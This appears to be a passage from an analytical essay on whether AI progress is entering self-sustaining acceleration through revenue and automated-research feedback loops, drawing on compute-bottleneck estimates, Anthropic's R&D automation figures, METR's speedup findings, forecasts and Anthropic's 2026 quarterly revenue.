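Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic channels partly because they expect them to be slower. That is a good reason if the loop runs through a country's GDP, but a weaker one for a company that can rent $5.0 billion of compute in a quarter. Slower feedback also counts in full towards the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the threshold doesn't depend on how long each round takes. With a research channel of 0.56, the revenue channels would need to add only 0.44 to reach the threshold. Most estimates of the revenue loop's gain from company revenue are at least that high, although they probably include growth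 that compute didn't cause. With a research channel of 0.19, the revenue channels would need to add 0.81, which is much harder to believe. So the finding that AI isn't yet in self-sustaining acceleration may be right for the research loop alone but wrong for the two loops together.

### Experiments need chips

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. If the tests need a lot of compute, the researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips, and the research loop will slow until it moves only as fast as the company can buy more chips.

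Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, so clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments, and complements if σ is below 1, so adding one is of little use without adding the other.

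The next table shows total research effort when a company adds researchers, human or AI, but keeps its compute fixed. It uses the formula in Whitfill and Wu's model and gives labour and compute equal weight.

| Researchers | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 2.0 | 1 |

With a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the effort. In Whitfill and Wu's model, automating research with fixed compute then leads to explosive progress only if a constant number of human researchers would have led to it anyway, a condition they find implausible.

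They estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on wages, headcounts and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

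The two results differ because computation got much cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they were buying computation, which got cheaper, this suggests that they were using it in place of researchers. If they were buying large experiments, which got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.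 The second is especially sensitive to this, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the research loop depends on the revenue loop, or on investors, for its chips. But buying more chips helps less if the company also trains bigger models. When research compute and training compute both double, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before. To run more experiments, it has to devote a larger share of its compute to research or learn more from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. AI researchers might be good at designing such tests, which would ease the bottleneck.

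Some algorithms also need a large training run before they become useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising only algorithmic quality to 100 changes nothing, raising only training compute to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. Under this formula, the research loop would stall without new chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because companies kept paying for such runs. Academic laboratories with few chips look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, and an AI company short of compute might do the same.

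### How research helps revenue

Better algorithms also reduce the cost of serving customers. If a model needs half the compute to answer a question, the same chips can answer twice as many questions. The company can sell the extra answers if it has customers waiting, or move the spare chips to research if it doesn't. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic credits its strong finances partly to better use of its computing power. The same algorithmic improvements let a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips.

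Faster research also brings new products sooner. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus says that new models drive usage and revenue, and that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A company that fell behind in automating research could therefore lose customers to one that released better models more often.

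Anthropic seems to regard automated research as necessary for its future revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the public version of its prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or letting AI improve itself, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A prospectus has to warn investors about what could go wrong, so the claim is not a forecast that the loop will close.

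### Better at research, no better for customers

The research loop can also run without revenue growth, because it needs only narrow capabilities, while revenue depends on broad ones. An AI that got steadily better at making training code run faster, but no better at handling a client's vague request, could speed up its own development without attracting new customers.

Broad capability will accelerate too only if the benefit it gets from better algorithms doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose the feedback in algorithms has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithmic progress is speeding up. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes the next improvement 0.2% less useful for broad work, perhaps because the company lacks training data for that work. The combined strength is then 1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capability slows even while algorithmic progress speeds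 up.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely than one in broad capabilities. AI learns most easily from tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as optimising an algorithm. Mathematics and much of programming are also tasks of this kind, and companies pay a great deal for programming. The revenue loop and the AI research loop therefore overlap in coding more than the division between narrow and broad suggests. They overlap less in work such as design or management, where it is hard to check automatically whether a result is good.

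Even narrow progress may reach a limit. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and a better model might keep improving for longer.

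A company also has to divide its chips between research and customers. Suppose it uses 60% of its compute for research and 40% for customers, then moves a quarter of the customers' share to research. Research immediately gets 17% more compute. But if the company was already turning customers away, its revenue could fall by up to 25%, which would reduce its next compute budget. The move makes sense if the research produces results quickly or if investors will cover the gap. Anthropic is in a good position to take that risk because it uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving customers and has a very large cash reserve.

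### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research work, oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. The R&D Automation Index measures the first of these on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision.

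In August, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its index of this work on internal records such as Slack messages.

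The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking its work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several other figures, and each has a similar problem:

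- Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.
- Claude Mythos Preview made a small model's training code run about 52 times as fast, compared with about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance.
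- Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.
- In 129 research sessions that had gone off course, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had managed 51%. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher made a poor choice, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

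The strongest evidence comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

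The pace of progress can double without a gain above 1. A loop with gain θ multiplies the effect of outside trends by 1/(1 − θ), so a research loop that went from no effect to a gain of 0.5 would eventually double the pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to gains of 0.23 to 0.67, which includes the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' central figures. This conversion assumes that AI caused the whole speedup and that the pace has settled. If progress is still speeding up, the gain could be higher, even above 1.

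Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. The acceleration is also much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, one can argue that the pace changed only once, with a single jump at Mythos.

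The revenue loop could have caused part of the speedup. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times what it was a year earlier, and some of that money paid for larger training runs and more experiments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. That points towards better algorithms, but it doesn't show whether AI found them or people found them with the help of more experiments.

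### How to tell the loops apart

The clearest test would be to measure progress at constant compute. If a company kept its chips for training and experiments fixed while it switched to AI systems that were better at research, any speedup would come from the research loop. Holding only training compute fixed wouldn't be enough, because revenue also pays for the compute used in experiments.

No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for a test, but published figures could allow a rough version. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives the company's own figures for pretraining loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If OpenAI also published the training compute for each model, researchers could use a scaling law to subtract the effect of extra chips and see whether the remaining improvement was speeding up.

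Gaps in the series would make this difficult. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because most of the progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Loss also depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, and Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

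Experiments inside a company would give better answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human staff. A randomised trial could also compare teams using the newest model with teams using an older one. A company could more cheaply ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, experiments would be a serious bottleneck, and the research loop would need the revenue loop to pay for its chips.

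The timing of a slowdown would also help show which loop was driving progress. If a company's revenue stopped growing and investors didn't make up the difference, its supply of new compute would dry up only after the chips it had already ordered arrived, which could take a year or two. If the research loop stalled for lack of good ideas, progress would slow within months, even while new data centres were still opening. If a company's unreleased models pulled further and further ahead on research tasks while the models it sold earned little more than before, that would be a sign of a strong research loop that customers weren't paying for.

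## Forecasts of the pace before broad automation

No AI company has yet run the tests that would measure the revenue and research loops separately, so forecasters have to assume how strong each link will be. Those who expect fast progress mostly assume that revenue will keep rising steeply as models improve, while those who expect a slowdown differ in which link they doubt.

### Forecasts of fast growth

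The forecast that uses revenue most directly is in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. It predicts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI worth more to the leading company than all its human software engineers. The forecasters guess how much that company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, then use their fit of revenue to ECI scores to convert the guess into a level of capability. A simulation of compute and algorithms gives the date when AI reaches that level. Estimating the date from capability lets them account for slower data-centre construction or for AI speeding up research, which a simple extrapolation of revenue over time would miss.

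Daniel Kokotajlo's three forecasting methods gave about the same date. He thought they also agreed with a separate estimate of between mid-2027 and early 2028, based on the pace of progress since 2025. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The forecasters' median estimate is that Anthropic's revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, its run rate would rise from $81 billion at the end of October to $1 trillion between February and May 2028.

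The simulation doesn't contain a full revenue loop. It uses a projected series for compute, so lower revenue wouldn't leave the simulated company with fewer chips. It uses revenue only as an indicator of how capable the models are. The dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no new regulation or voluntary slowdowns.

On the research loop, Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. A company selling shares benefits from sounding close to a breakthrough, but meeting this definition would also trigger extra safety rules, which gives Anthropic some reason not to exaggerate.

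80,000 Hours relies more on the revenue loop itself, arguing that each doubling of revenue buys more than twice the computing power. It acknowledges that competition and falling usefulness could weaken the returns, but says they haven't been strong enough to do so in recent history.

Even so, its author thinks progress will quite likely slow gradually after 2028 and speed up again in the 2030s, once AI overcomes weaknesses such as poor long-term planning. In between, AI would be useful enough to earn substantial revenue and keep investment going. The revenue loop wouldn't have to accelerate, but revenue would have to keep funding research. Otherwise, progress might have to wait for cheaper hardware. The computing power a dollar buys grows 30% to 40% each year, so a training run that nobody could afford today would cost about a twentieth as much in ten years.

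### Where others expect the loop to weaken

Epoch AI doubts the link from money to compute. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of the chips from other companies, and Epoch AI expects this to stop being possible within a few years.

OpenAI's plans already show growth slowing somewhat. The company forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, after growing threefold a year until then. Computing power will grow faster than capacity because newer chips are more efficient. The big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which Epoch AI thinks is enough to increase the world's AI compute two- to threefold annually.

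This contradicts Kokotajlo's forecast less than it seems to. He expects an Automated Coder by early 2028, when OpenAI and Anthropic could still be expanding faster than the chip industry. The slowdown would matter much more on Halstead's estimate, which gives a 40% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2030. In that case, the companies might have to make the last improvements while their compute grows much more slowly.

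Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 because he doubts the link from compute to capability. If he is right, each extra ECI point would take more compute, so the 15 points that the AI Futures Project's fit associates with a tenfold increase in revenue would take longer to arrive. Revenue growth would slow even if customers valued each point as much as before.

Ege Erdil doubts the loop's link from capability to revenue. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that AI revenue growth is likely to slow well before AI can do all remote work, a point he expects to be about two decades away. He also doubts that AI could greatly accelerate its own development through software research alone. He is not sceptical of feedback loops in general, and he helped develop the train-once, deploy-many argument, which 80,000 Hours uses to support its case for rapid growth. He disagrees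 with the faster forecasts mainly about how long AI will take to learn the parts of a job that it still does badly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility of diminishing economic returns, in which models keep improving as scaling laws predict but the improvement is no longer worth its cost. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued. If this became common, companies might weaken the feedback loop by spending less of their revenue on compute, whereas most forecasts assume they will keep reinvesting it.

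### How earlier forecasts turned out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated AI revenue and investment in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He noted that OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months and considered what would happen if that continued. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes the growth of a fictional leading company. The New York Times made OpenAI's own projections public in September 2024.

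| Forecast | For when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: OpenAI's run rate reaches $10 billion | late 2024 or early 2025 | $6 billion at the end of 2024, over $20 billion a year later |
| Aschenbrenner: one company earns $100 billion a year from AI | mid-2026 | Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in late October |
| Aschenbrenner: the world invests $500 billion a year in AI | 2026 | approaching $1 trillion |
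| Aschenbrenner: the largest training cluster equals about 1 million H100 chips | 2026 | xAI was planning one equal to about 1.4 million |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company has 2 gigawatts and the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s | late 2025 | OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 1.7 million |
| OpenAI: revenue of $11.6 billion | 2025 | about $13 billion |

(The last outcome comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, which says that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025.)

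Aschenbrenner's revenue forecasts were somewhat early. If its revenue grew steadily, OpenAI would have passed $10 billion around June 2025, a few months later than he forecast. If Anthropic reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026, he will have been off by half a year in a forecast made two years ahead. But he underestimated investment in compute by about half. Because investment grew faster than he expected while revenue grew more slowly, the fast growth in data centres doesn't show that the revenue loop was stronger than he thought.

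OpenAI did better than its 2025 projection. In 2024 it expected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, and by late 2025 its forecasts implied about that much in 2028. However, Hindustan Times reports that it is now behind its internal targets for the end of 2026.

*AI 2027* was almost exactly right about electrical power, but its estimate of computing power was nearly 50% too high. Its predictions about capabilities were much bolder. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents would speed up AI research enough in 2027 to bring superintelligence by early 2028, a prediction that can't yet be checked.

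In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasters were grading their own predictions and excluded older ones from the calculation, including those about compute in late 2025. They found that coding uplift was further behind than other measures, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They also overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

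Erdil's doubts about revenue have fared worse so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than in 2024, and growth then sped up again. But his forecast covers decades, so one good year for AI companies is weak evidence of whether their revenue can approach the wages of all remote workers.

None of these results is a strong test of the revenue loop. Someone could have predicted OpenAI's revenue quite well by drawing a straight line on a logarithmic chart, without any view on whether compute was causing the growth. People are also more likely to remember bold forecasts that came roughly true than ones that failed.

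### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which is the latest evidence against the fast forecasts. The table's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total of about $4.6 billion minus revenue from the earlier quarters.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
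| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 130% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth in the third quarter was therefore close to what it had been at the end of 2025. The first half of 2026, when coding agents had just become good enough for many companies to delegate work to them, looks like the exception. Growth slowed to 47%, but the earlier pace could hardly have lasted, since another year at 144% a quarter would have multiplied revenue 35-fold.

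Growth slowed more during the summer than the quarterly figures show. The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was $10 billion higher than a month earlier. The run rate was therefore about $71 billion at the end of September, only 5% above the third quarter's average of $68 billion a year. If revenue had grown steadily by 14% a month, equivalent to 47% a quarter, September's run rate would have been about $77 billion.

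If Anthropic bases its run rate on the latest month's revenue, the figures fit growth of roughly 5% a month within the third quarter, followed by 14% in October. A different definition could make the dip in growth look larger or smaller than it was.

#### Stronger rivals

Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* names OpenAI and cheaper Chinese models as competitors to Anthropic, and reports that Meta and Microsoft, two significant Anthropic customers, were using their own AI tools more. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* adds that better open models had encouraged some developers to switch. Mowshowitz also blames problems with Anthropic's own products, including how it retains customers' data when they use Claude Fable.

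OpenAI's gains can't explain most of Anthropic's slowdown. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, an increase of about $3.3 billion. Even if all of that increase had gone to Anthropic instead, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by only about 75%. Astra, the OpenAI model that impressed many customers, came out in September, too late to affect revenue in July and August.

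Cheaper rivals could have reduced Anthropic's revenue by more than they earned themselves. When a customer switches to an open model at a tenth of the price, Anthropic loses $10 for every $1 the new supplier earns. There are no good figures for how many customers did this.

#### Lower prices and lost sales

Some of the slowdown came from Anthropic's own decisions. Price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. The company also reduced sales for distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's output. Business Standard reports that these sales had made up 5% to 7% of revenue.

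If Anthropic had lost distillation sales equal to 7% of its second-quarter revenue, the loss would be another $800 million. Adding both amounts back gives growth of about 59%, so these changes account for some of the fall from 144%, but at most about an eighth of it.

#### The time of year

Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use falls in the third quarter, presumably because people take holidays. October's rebound fits this. But there was no obvious lull in the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was higher than in the whole first half of the year. A seasonal effect is still possible, because fast growth could have hidden it and Anthropic's agents did far less office work in 2025.

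#### Too little compute

Anthropic says that demand exceeded its computing capacity, and its $5.0 billion of short-term compute supports this. A shortage could easily limit sales, but it doesn't explain the timing of the slowdown. Anthropic had frequent outages in the spring, when revenue was growing fastest, and was renting much more capacity by the summer. A company with too many customers also has little reason to cut prices. A shortage may have reduced sales in both quarters without causing much of the difference in growth between them.

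#### A nearing limit

Mint quotes a PitchBook analyst, Harrison Rolfes, who thinks Anthropic is "reaching this inflection point". Customers are showing some signs of resistance. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic launched a faster, cheaper version of Fable in November, as some companies were reducing their spending on AI.

October's growth is evidence against a general limit. A company's growth should keep falling as it nears a limit, but Anthropic's monthly growth seems to have almost tripled after the summer. Only about 11,900 customers had spent $100,000 or more with Anthropic in the previous year, which leaves many large firms that it has barely sold to. A limit on one product, such as coding agents for firms that already use them heavily, is more plausible and harder to rule out from total revenue.

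Most likely, the burst of demand for coding agents faded at about the same time as competition and unpopular models made the summer worse. The slowdown would then be real but temporary.

#### What Anthropic expects next

In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, according to people who attended the meeting. To reach that from $81 billion, its run rate would have to grow by about 17% a month in November and December, a little faster than in October. That pace is equivalent to about 6.3-fold growth a year, which is within the AI Futures Project's range of five- to sevenfold.

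Outside estimates were lower. PYMNTS reports that investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, while Business Standard reports that figure as the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's current level. Anthropic passed that figure in October.

Investors seem to have regained their confidence since. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* cites a Guardian report that demand was about six times the number of shares on offer. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about 22 times its October run rate, which makes sense only if buyers expect revenue to grow substantially. They may be wrong, and sentiment about AI shares had been much worse only weeks earlier.

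Anthropic's longer-term target, which PYMNTS reports as $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, is far below the fast forecasts. If Anthropic meets its year-end goal, its 2026 revenue will be about $56 billion, so reaching the target would require revenue to grow a little less than twofold a year. Fivefold annual growth would bring 2028 revenue to about $1.4 trillion, seven times the target. Companies often set targets that they expect to beat, and this one may be out of date. However, meeting it would bring in only just enough revenue to keep Anthropic's compute bill, under the contracts it has signed, at its present share of revenue.
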